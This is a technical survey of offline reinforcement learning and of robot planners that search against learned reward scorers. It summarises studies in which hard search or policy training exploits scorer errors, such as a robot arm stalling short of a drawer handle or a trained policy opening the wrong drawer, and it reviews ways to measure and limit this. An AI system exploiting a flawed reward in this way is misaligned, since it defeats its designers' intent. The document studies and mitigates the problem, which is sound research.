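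## Choosing from fixed data, where mistakes bring no correction

A planner that keeps acting can recover from many overestimates, because it goes on to try the actions it overrates and sees the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the planner has to choose a policy using only logs of past decisions, and its estimates don't change if the policy disappoints. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and customer management as examples of where this approach is needed. Accurate simulators of patients, students and customers are hard to build, and a planner that experiments on real people early in its learning can harm them.

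### One sample against a hundred

Suppose a planner has 100 samples of action A, averaging 0.6, and one sample of action B, which gave 0.7. The planner's confidence intervals extend 1/√n on either side of each estimate, where n is the number of samples. This is one standard error if individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

| Action | Samples | Estimate | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
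|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

A pessimistic planner chooses A. A greedy planner chooses B because of a single reward. An optimistic planner also chooses B, because B's upper bound is 1.0 higher than A's. Only 0.1 of that lead comes from B's estimate, and the other 0.9 comes from having so little data on B.

In a bandit problem, this ignorance would be a good reason to try B. Suppose the true values of A and B are 0.6 and 0.5, and every further trial of B returns exactly 0.5. A planner that kept updating its estimates would switch to A after 26 more trials, having lost 2.6 in total. If it had instead committed to B, it would lose 0.1 per action, or 1,000 over 10,000 actions, and its interval for B would never narrow.

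The optimistic regret proof limits each loss to the width of the chosen action's interval, which is useful only because trying the action narrows it. With fixed data, a pessimistic planner gets a different limit. If the bounds are valid, then

v(best) − v(chosen) ≤ v(best) − L(chosen) ≤ v(best) − L(best) ≤ U(best) − L(best),

where v is the true value and L and U are the lower and upper bounds. The middle step holds because the planner chose the action with the highest lower bound. So the loss is at most the width of the best action's interval, however little the planner knows about the others. Xiao and colleagues treat this inequality as folklore and note that its logic is the same as the logic behind optimism. A similar argument compares the planner's choice with any other action. In the example, the pessimistic planner can do at most 0.2 worse than A, whatever B turns out to be worth.

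Many systems fall between these two cases because they start with a fixed dataset and then learn from their own actions. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, 2025) finds that pessimism works better over a short period of use, because an optimistic planner explores too much at first, but that optimism works better over a long one. If the length of use is unknown, the planner should start out pessimistic and gradually become optimistic.

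### Why greedy choice needs data about every policy

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from a general limit on the loss of any planner that maximizes an estimate e instead of the true value v:

loss ≤ min over x of [(v(best) − v(x)) + (v(x) − e(x))] + max over x of [e(x) − v(x)].

The minimum is small if the planner has at least one good option that it doesn't badly underrate, but the maximum is small only if it doesn't badly overrate any option. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, while a large underestimate does little harm if another good option has an accurate estimate.

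Their illustration has 1,000 actions. One succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1 per cent of the time, and the data contain one trial of each. The probability that all 999 of those trials failed is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 4 in 100,000. So almost certainly, at least one poor action has a perfect record and the good action does not. As in the ten-action example with unequal noise, the highest estimates come from the least reliable data. A greedy planner therefore picks an action worth 0.01, and more data on the good action would not help. With a half-width of 1/√n, the pessimistic planner picks the good action, because its lower bound is about 0.98 and the others are 0 or less.

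A thousand actions may sound contrived, but in problems with many states the planner is choosing among whole policies. On a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves from each, there are 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Let u be the limit on the error in a policy's estimated value, and let its gap be the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. If a planner subtracts α times the uncertainty from each estimate, Buckman and colleagues show that, with high probability,

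loss ≤ min over policies of [gap + (1 + α) × u] + (1 − α) × max over policies of u.

Suppose u is 0.05 for the best policy and 0.8 for the policy with the least data. The limit is 0.85 when α is 0 (greedy choice) and 0.10 when α is 1, because the term for the largest uncertainty drops out. More pessimism never raises the limit, since the best policy's uncertainty can't exceed the largest one. Buckman and colleagues still expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1 in general, which is possible because the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss.

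Greedy choice needs data informative about every policy, which Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage, while pessimistic choice needs only single-policy coverage, or data about one good policy.

The amount of data needed also depends on the method. Suppose a log records random choices between two actions, in sequences of 20 steps. A planner that evaluates a fixed sequence of actions by reweighting whole logged sequences can use only those that match it, about one in a million. But if the environment has just one state, even a modest log shows what each action does. Methods that estimate a value for each state and action use this, and need data only on the states and actions that the policy visits. Jiang and Xie caution that these methods often need more than a model that can represent the true values.

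Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems are usually close to the worst case for greedy choice. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and most policies have little data, so the planner will overrate some of them and will probably pick a bad one. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the overestimates are spread widely among the policies.

### Gridworld and game experiments

Buckman and colleagues compare two pessimistic penalties. An uncertainty-aware planner subtracts more from its value estimates where it has less data, as pessimistic reward models for language models also do. A proximal planner subtracts more the further a policy departs from the logged behaviour. This amounts to assuming maximum uncertainty about every action, so the penalty remains even when data are plentiful.

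The first tests compared both pessimistic planners with a greedy planner and with plain imitation of the logged data. They used an 8 × 8 grid in which each move had its own probability of reward and one move in five went in a random direction. One experiment fixed the data at 2,000 steps and varied the policy that collected them from random to optimal. Another used a policy that acted at random half the time and varied the amount of data from a single step to 200,000. Each result was an average over 1,000 trials.

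| Method | Data that suit it | With ever more data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Collected by a good policy | Stays at the level of that policy |
| Greedy | Varied, covering nearly every policy | Approaches the best policy |
| Proximal | Collected by a good policy | Improves on imitation but may stay below the best policy |
| Uncertainty-aware | Covering the states that good policies visit | Approaches the best policy |

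The trends in the experiments agreed with the theory's predictions in the table. The uncertainty-aware planner did best overall. It can also use a log that mixes a few expert runs with a lot of random behaviour, though the random behaviour would make an imitator perform worse.

For the second set of tests, Buckman and colleagues used four games from MinAtar, a suite of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 steps of data per run. They had no sound way to measure a neural network's uncertainty, so they tested only the proximal kind of pessimism. Greedy planners did well on random data and badly on data from a near-optimal player, and imitators did the opposite. The pessimistic planner mostly matched the better of the two, except in Freeway, where it barely improved on imitation even though the greedy planner was nearly optimal at intermediate levels of randomness.

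The game results are weaker evidence than the gridworld results, because each is an average of three runs and performance swung widely during training. In both settings, Buckman and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by hand after trying several values. They note that this tuning requires testing policies in the environment, which a planner with only fixed data cannot do.

### The same worst case for all three rules

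Chen and colleagues describe optimism as "inherently inapplicable" to fixed data. They illustrate pessimism with two actions, much like A and B, where one action has all but one of the samples. In their example the well-sampled action is better, and the pessimistic rule picks it with high probability. If the other action were better, the same rule would still reject it with high probability.

The A and B example shows how much this matters. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The losses below are averaged over the datasets the planner might have received.

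| Rule | Loss if B is worth 0.2 | Loss if B is worth 1.0 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Greedy | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Optimistic | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule in this family has a clear advantage in the worst case. Let m be the number of samples of the least-sampled action. For any algorithm, there is some problem on which its expected loss is at least of order 1/√m. They then consider every rule that adds or subtracts up to √(2 log(k/δ)/n) for an action with n samples, where k is the number of actions and δ is a small probability of failure. The worst-case loss of each of these rules is at most

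12 × √(log(k/δ) / m).

Optimistic, greedy and pessimistic choice are all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning no algorithm has a much smaller worst-case loss. The worst-case loss depends on the action with the fewest samples, and no way of ranking the estimates can replace the missing data. The guarantee is also loose. With ten actions and 1,000 samples of each, it limits the loss to about 0.7 when the largest possible loss is 1.

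Worst-case performance doesn't distinguish the rules, so Xiao and colleagues look for an algorithm that comes close to the best possible performance on every individual problem. Such algorithms exist for bandits, where performance is measured by long-run regret, but none exist for fixed data. The proof uses two problems in which the values of two actions are swapped. A rule that favours one action does better on one problem and worse on the other, and greedy choice balances the two best. But on each problem, greedy choice loses far more than a rule that favours the better action, and the ratio of their losses grows without limit as the number of samples grows.

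That ratio can exaggerate the practical difference. With 1,600 samples of each action and a small lean, the formula gives greedy choice a loss more than 28,000 times the other rule's, but both losses are below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Differences large enough to matter arise when some actions have little data, as B does.

### Which data favour which rule

Xiao and colleagues derive a limit on each rule's expected loss to see when the rule works. In these limits, gap(i) is how far action i falls short of the best action, and w(i) is the full width of its interval, √(8 log(k/δ)/n) with n samples. Each limit also includes a small added term, δ.

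| Rule | Limit on the loss | When the limit is small |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | min over i of [gap(i) + w(i)] | Some good action has many samples |
| Optimistic | min over i of [gap(i) + largest w among actions worse than i] | Every action worse than some good one has many samples |
| Greedy | min over i of [gap(i) + ½w(i) + ½ × largest w among actions worse than i] | Some good action and every action worse than it have many samples |

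Suppose a hospital's records mostly describe one effective treatment and include only a few uses of several poor ones. A pessimistic planner will choose the effective treatment, but an optimistic planner will probably choose a poor one. If doctors had instead used all the poor treatments often and the good ones rarely, the optimistic planner would choose a good treatment and the pessimistic planner a poor one. This second case requires broader data, because even one poor treatment with few records can mislead the optimistic planner.

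Xiao and colleagues count how often each pattern would occur by chance. They pick a set of actions at random and give those actions unlimited data and every other action one sample. Suppose there are ten actions, and the five with unlimited data rank 2nd, 4th, 5th, 8th and 10th by true value. The pessimistic limit is the gap of the 2nd-best action. The optimistic limit depends on finding an action for which every worse action has unlimited data. The 9th-best qualifies because only the 10th is worse, but the 8th-best does not because the 9th has a single sample. The optimistic limit is therefore at least the gap of the 9th-best action.

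Pessimism has the smaller limit unless the five well-sampled actions are the five worst. Five actions can be chosen from ten in 252 ways, so this exception has a probability of 1 in 252, and pessimism has the smaller limit at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Even in the exception, optimism's advantage is only the difference between the 5th-best action and the 6th-best. With two actions, one of them well sampled, pessimism has the smaller limit at least 50 per cent of the time. The same count applies when pessimism is compared with greedy choice.

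This result compares upper limits on the loss, and a rule with a larger limit can still lose less in practice. The count also treats every set of well-sampled actions as equally likely, which is rarely true of real logs. Competent people choose good actions more often, which favours pessimism, but people can also avoid a good action because it is new or expensive.

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations to compare actual losses. One set had 100 actions, with true values spaced evenly between 0 and 1. Pessimism did best when 30 per cent of the data came from the best action, or from the 10th-best, and the rest was spread evenly. Optimism did best when the best action, or the ten best, had hardly any data. In a second set, with only two actions, optimism and pessimism each did better on half of the problems.

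In the closest test of the counting result, a randomly chosen half or quarter of the actions were well sampled. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 1. So the pattern holds for actual losses in these synthetic problems, although the share of wins doesn't show how large the differences were.

Xiao and colleagues use another criterion that does separate the rules. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. This difficulty shrinks as 1/√n when that action has n samples. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while optimistic and greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose two actions differ by 0.1 and the worse one has a single sample. However much data the better action has, optimistic choice loses at least 0.05 on average and greedy choice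 at least 0.046, while the pessimistic loss goes to zero as that data grows. But this criterion is strictest when the best action has plenty of data, which is where pessimism works well anyway.

### When the prior is right

If the planner knows how likely different problems are, it needs neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, prove that greedy choice, which takes the action with the highest estimate after shrinkage towards the prior, then has the smallest average loss of any rule. This action is the best choice for every possible dataset, so the rule is best on average over all of them. A bonus would favour actions for information that the planner can never use.

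The greedy planner here picks the action with the highest adjusted estimate, which can differ from the one with the highest raw average. Suppose the prior for both A and B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The adjusted estimates are then 0.58 for A and 0.51 for B, so the greedy planner picks A, as a pessimist would. If the prior mean is 0.8 instead, the estimates are 0.64 for A and 0.80 for B, so it picks B, as an optimist would. B has only one sample, so its adjusted estimate stays close to the prior mean, and the choice depends on whether a typical untested action is better than A.

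Adjustment also corrects the planner's choice in the example with 1,000 actions. If the planner starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an action with one success in one trial gets an adjusted estimate of 2/3, well below the good action's 0.99. The planner chooses correctly even though that prior is badly wrong about the 999 poor actions. Other errors in the prior would do more damage, and Aouali and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it assumes a correct prior.

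A good prior can partly make up for missing coverage. Aouali and colleagues assume that actions share hidden factors, as films share genres, so data on one film improve the estimates for similar films. They tested their method on simulated problems with 1,000 logged decisions and between 10 and 100,000 actions. With 100,000 actions, at least 99,000 had no data. The method's advantage over a Bayesian planner without shared factors grew with the number of actions.

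Pessimism remains useful for other kinds of estimate. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) combines pessimism with estimates that give logged rewards more weight when the logging policy rarely chose the action. These weights can be very large, which makes the estimates noisy.

Doing without a penalty is harder when the agent plans over many steps. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over models of the environment and train an agent to do well on average across them. The agent can base its actions on what it has observed since it started acting, so it regains some ability to correct mistakes. In a bandit example, this approach does well on poor-quality data where pessimism fails. In more realistic tasks, Ni and colleagues find that without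 the penalty, they have to train the agent on long simulated sequences to keep its value estimates from becoming too high.

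## Robot planners that search against learned rewards

If a robot's value estimates come from a scorer trained beforehand, the robot can act thousands of times without correcting them. It observes where its arm goes but gets no feedback on how good the result was, so the scorer keeps its original errors. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested what happens when a planner searches hard against such a scorer. On most of their tasks, the robot did worse than the simple policy it had started from.

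### The planner and its tasks

The planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), a standard method that tries many random variations of a plan. The plan comes from a copied policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner does the following:

1. It works out what the copied policy would do over the next 20 steps.
2. It makes 256 versions of that plan by adding random noise to the actions.
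3. It simulates each version and adds up the scorer's ratings along the way.
4. It averages the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. It executes the first action of the averaged plan, then starts again.

A plan's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is the temperature. At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores one point higher than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At λ = 0.01, or hard search, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the planner in effect executes only the top-scoring plan.

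The scorer is a small neural network trained on comparisons. A labeller watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, or answers "can't tell". Training adjusts the network so that the difference between the clips' total scores predicts the labeller's choice. A "can't tell" answer is treated as an even chance of either choice. Bakshi and Bose held back 10 per cent of the comparisons to measure accuracy.

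Two of the tasks involve simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each has 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 per cent for Hopper. In the other main tasks, a simulated arm from the Meta-World benchmark opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program labelled up to 2,000 pairs for each of these tasks, with noise added deliberately, and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 per cent of them. Bakshi and Bose also each labelled 300 pairs from the drawer task without knowing the true rewards, and agreed with the true ranking on nearly 98 per cent of the pairs they could decide.

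Three controls help locate the cause of any drop in performance. Running the copied policy directly shows what the robot achieves without a planner. Uniform averaging gives all 256 plans equal weight, which shows how much the added noise hurts performance. A perfect scorer uses the true reward, which shows what the same search could achieve with no scoring errors. The planner also simulates its plans with the exact physics of the task, so a faulty world model can't explain the results.

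### Harder search, lower return

The table gives the true return, which is the total true reward in an episode. For the arm, it also gives the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Task and labels | Copied policy | Uniform averaging | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
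| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

The scorer that best predicted held-out choices in the study led to the worst result. It was trained on one person's 300 drawer comparisons and had an accuracy of 0.97. Under hard search against it, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy opened it in all 10. Human labels did better on the plate task, where hard search scored 1,066 with them and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs.

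The Hopper results are weak evidence against the learned scorer, because hard search also lowered the perfect scorer's return, from 575 to 396. The hopper usually fell over before the episode ended, and planning only 20 steps ahead can fail to account for this risk.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, switching from gentle to hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but cut the plate return from 977 to 319. On the window task, hard search helped at every label count, raising the return from 295 under uniform averaging to between 375 and 392. Adding noise to the copied plan lowers the return only slightly on that task, and using the scorer to pick the better versions more than offsets the loss.

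Recordings of the drawer task show two kinds of failure. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered and stayed there. The scorer's rating of the episode rose as the true return fell, which Bakshi and Bose interpret as extremal Goodhart. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the scorer's rating of what the robot did also fell. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept choosing plans that scored well at the time but not after it replanned, a repeated form of the optimizer's curse. They present neither explanation as proven.

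The losses also appeared in other set-ups. When the planner used a learned physics model, harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. With the same physics model and a perfect scorer, hard search still beat the copied policy on both tasks. But a learned physics model can itself cause failures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when there are many policies to choose from, such a model will almost inevitably rank some policy above a better one. Bakshi and Bose also trained a scorer on camera images. It was about as accurate on held-out pairs as the original, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

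Some robots use a simpler search, sampling several actions and executing the one that a verifier rates highest. Bakshi and Bose found that with a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, choosing the highest-rated of 16 actions gave a return of 530 on a drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing the highest-rated action beat the single action at every number of samples tested.

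*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that, on a task that involves twisting a light bulb, choosing the best of eight sampled action sequences cut the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9 for an early version of the policy but made two later versions worse. It attributes the worse results to randomness that sampling added to actions already close to the best, so scoring errors may have played no part.

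### How much gain a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how much of a planner's apparent improvement can be false. Let w be the factor by which the planner multiplies a plan's weight, compared with weighting all plans equally, so that w averages 1 over the 256 plans. The learned gain is the weighted average score minus the plain average score. The true gain is the same difference calculated from the plans' true values. If e is a plan's error, its score minus its true value, then

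learned gain − true gain = average of (w − 1) × (e − average e).

An error that all the plans share cancels out. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the product of two quantities. One is the error spread σ, the standard deviation of the errors across the 256 plans. The other is the distance moved s, the square root of the average of (w − 1)². Therefore

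true gain ≥ learned gain − σ × s.

The right-hand side is the certified gain, the most anyone can guarantee from the error spread alone. If the planner splits all its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). Suppose the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5.

| Plans kept out of 256 | Distance moved | Learned gain | Certified gain |
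|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.95 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

The top plan of 256 scores about 2.8 above the average, but with an error spread of 0.5, the error on a single plan can be as large as 0.5 × √256 = 8. In this worst case, the scorer is almost exactly right about the other 255 plans. If the top plan were the one overrated by 8, its true value would be 5.2 below average. If the errors were instead normal and unrelated to the true values, its true value would be about 2.1 above average. A planner can't distinguish these cases from the error spread alone.

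Adding plans weakens the guarantee. With 1,024 plans, the top score rises to only about 3.2 above average, while the possible error doubles to 16. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same square-root growth for language models that choose the highest-scoring of N answers. The general inequality behind that result allows for some error even when the model doesn't select among answers. Bakshi and Bose's version measures errors relative to their average, so its limit on the error is zero when the planner doesn't search.

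The weights with the highest certified gain follow a simple rule. Plans below a cutoff score get no weight, and each plan above it gets a weight proportional to the amount by which it exceeds the cutoff:

w = max(0, (score − cutoff) / λ).

Bakshi and Bose call these χ² weights, after the χ² divergence, which equals s². They prove that the temperature is best when λ × s equals the error spread, a condition the planner can check from its own weights. In the example, the rule gives weight to about 40 per cent of the plans, and the certified gain is 0.53.

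Sometimes the planner can't certify any gain. By the same inequality, the learned gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores, so

certified gain ≤ (score spread − error spread) × s.

If the error spread is at least as large as the score spread, this limit is never above zero, and the best guarantee comes from not searching. When true values are scaled to best fit the scores, this happens if the scores have no positive correlation with true value across the plans. Some searches are still unsafe when the correlation is positive. With an error spread of 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, the top plan of 256 has a certified gain of −5.2.

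The guarantee applies to one choice among simulated plans, but an episode contains 150 or 200 such choices. On the plate task, the true gains from selection were positive in total, yet the robot's return fell. The planner executed only the first action of each 20-step plan before replanning, so the improvements in those plans did not carry over to the whole episode.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

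Held-out accuracy measures how well a scorer compares clips like those in its training data. But the planner needs the scorer to rank 256 versions of the same plan, often in states that the training data doesn't cover. Bakshi and Bose measured the correlation between scores and true values across those versions and found it was unrelated to the scorer's results on the usual checks.

The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but on the planner's own proposals the correlation between its scores and the values was 0.07. If scores and values are normally distributed, it would rank only about 52 per cent of proposal pairs correctly. The Hopper scorer looked much worse on its training data, where its ratings of single steps had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward. On the planner's proposals, its correlation was 0.66, which corresponds to ranking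 about 73 per cent of pairs correctly under the same assumption.

Part of the problem with human labels was undecided pairs. The labeller answered "can't tell" on 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they removed the 55 undecided pairs instead, hard search never opened it, even with the remaining pairs in their true order. Close comparisons are difficult for people, but a scorer needs them to learn to rank similar plans, and an accuracy figure based on decided pairs leaves them out.

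*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flawed scorer can also pass a second common check, a rising success rate. The study trained robot policies to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot's behaviour. Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance.

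After training, the policy succeeded more often and also opened the wrong drawer more often, each by about 10 percentage points. On a physical robot arm, successes rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent of trials, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. Policies trained on the true measure of task completion improved without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher than doing almost nothing, so training made it more common too. This was policy training rather than planning, but it offers a similar lesson about testing, that a scorer's average accuracy depends mostly on common, easy failures.

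### Why the ensemble understated the error

Using the certified gain requires the error spread, which the planner can't observe. A common substitute is the disagreement among an ensemble of scorers trained from different random starting points, where more disagreement is taken as a sign of larger error. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, disagreement among five scorers understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes.

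Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas that show how this happens. Suppose each of m scorers has a shared error, identical for all of them, plus an independent error of its own. Then

error variance of the average score = shared variance + individual variance / m,

average disagreement = individual variance × (m − 1) / m.

An error that all the scorers share doesn't affect how much they disagree. For example, if the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the individual errors 0.2, five scorers disagree by about 0.18, but the error of their average score is about 0.51, or 2.8 times as large. Training more scorers the same way would not close the gap.

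Analyzing the scores alone can't reveal an error that every scorer shares. Suppose every scorer overrates plans that hold the arm high. The scores would be the same if those plans really were better and the scorers were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

Ensemble members can also share errors outside robotics. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows a neural network ensemble whose estimated uncertainty is low in a region where all its members miss the true curve in a similar way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models for language models were more robust when their members were pretrained separately, but all the members still shared some errors.

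### Comparing the fixes

Bakshi and Bose tested several ways to limit the damage from hard search. One, a cautious ensemble, subtracts one standard deviation of its members' disagreement from their average score. Two others use χ² weights. One of these applies the weights to the ensemble's average score at a fixed temperature, and the other sets the temperature automatically. The last method replaces the unknown error spread with a value calibrated on the planner's own proposals.

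| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² weights, ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
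| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the planner was moving into states that the five scorers rated differently. It did not help on the plate task, probably because the scorers agreed about the plans they overrated. The χ² weights seem to help mainly by moving the planner less, since they gave about the same true return as ordinary exponential weights at the same distance from equal weighting.

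Calibration starts with 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, which an evaluator ranks. If c is the share of these pairs that the scorer puts in the same order, the estimated correlation between scores and true values is sin(π(c − ½)), assuming both are normally distributed. The planner then sets

error spread = score spread × √(1 − correlation²)

and uses the best χ² weights for that spread. If the scorer agrees with the evaluator on 75 of the 100 pairs, the correlation is 0.71 and the error spread is 0.71 times the score spread. With 50 or fewer agreements, the planner doesn't search. A sample of 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate. For a scorer no better than chance, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.16, so the planner will sometimes search when it shouldn't.

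In the table, the evaluator ranked pairs by their true return, which a real robot could not do. With this help, the calibrated planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return. But it beat the copied policy in only one of the five settings, Hopper. On the human-labelled drawer, it reached 852 by not searching at all. The rule was therefore good at preventing large losses, but it rarely used the scorer to improve on the copied policy. It also gave up some of the gain on the window task, where ordinary hard search works.

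Bakshi and Bose tested the cautious rule at 2,042 individual states in 13 settings, giving it the true error spread. It lost at none of them, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of the settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that makes 150 choices in an episode has many opportunities to reach such a state.

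Calibration was less reliable with human evaluators. When the person who had labelled the drawer data also ranked the 100 proposals, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. A scorer and its own labeller can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Both people also called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, and the pairs they decided were the easier ones, which made the scorer look better than it was. After a correction for the ties, the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs with the original labeller's rankings.

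Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer for the drawer task on 250 labelled pairs from the original data, ran the planner against it, and used another 250 labels on clips of the resulting behaviour. Hard search then had a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. With the cautious ensemble, the return was 975, higher than the copied policy's 898 and about the same as with 2,000 labels from the original data.

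The new labels restore the feedback that a fixed scorer lacks, because the training data now include the planner's overrated behaviour. Bakshi and Bose's theory supports this for rewards that are linear in known features. For such rewards, the number of labels sufficient to certify a gain grows in proportion to how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labelled clips did. But the experiment covered only one task and one round of extra labels.

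### Optimistic planning to collect labels

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), short for Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, uses optimism to decide which behaviour to label. It trains ensembles to predict rewards, the effects of actions and long-term value. The planner scores each imagined action sequence by its predicted return plus a bonus for uncertainty in each of the three predictions. It samples 512 sequences, keeps the best 64, samples new ones around them and repeats this for six rounds. It then executes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again.

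At regular intervals, the method selects pairs of clips for labelling, favouring those with a high predicted preference and high disagreement among the reward models. A program with access to the true reward supplies the labels. The total number of comparisons allowed is between 500 and 10,000, depending on the task. Once these are used up, a learned policy replaces the planner, without any bonus.

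Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with a version that had no optimism on ten Meta-World tasks. Averaged over training, the success rate was 76.1 per cent with optimism and 62.6 per cent without. The difference was largest on harder tasks. On opening a drawer, for example, the success rate was 77.7 per cent with optimism and 43.7 per cent without. Because these averages cover the whole training run, they mainly reflect faster learning with optimism.

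The bonus for uncertain rewards contributed little to this gain, as the average was still 75.5 per cent without it. Removing the bonus for uncertain effects of actions lowered the average to 69.8 per cent, and removing the optimistic choice of clips lowered it to 69.3 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning the effects of actions and choosing useful clips to compare.

UBP2 also has a regret bound, which assumes that the models are well calibrated, meaning that, with high probability, the true reward and the true effect of every action in every state lie within a known multiple of the stated uncertainty. Gaussian processes satisfy this condition if the true functions are smooth enough, but UBP2 uses ensembles of neural networks. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that such ensembles may not be calibrated, and Bakshi and Bose's factor of 2.8 shows how large the miscalibration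 can be.

Even with calibrated models, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows with the number of episodes N as √N × γ^(3/2) plus the accumulated error in the value estimates, where γ is the maximum information gain. For a Matérn kernel with six input variables and a smoothness of 1.5, γ grows as N^(2/3), so the bound grows as N^1.5, faster than the number of episodes.

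A planner doesn't always correct its errors by acting on its plans, either. UBP2 builds on TD-MPC2, a method that combines planning with a learned value function. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports persistent overestimation in this family of planners. The planner collects the data, but the value function also has to evaluate a separate learned policy that would choose different actions. Some overestimated actions therefore never appear in the data, so training doesn't correct their values.

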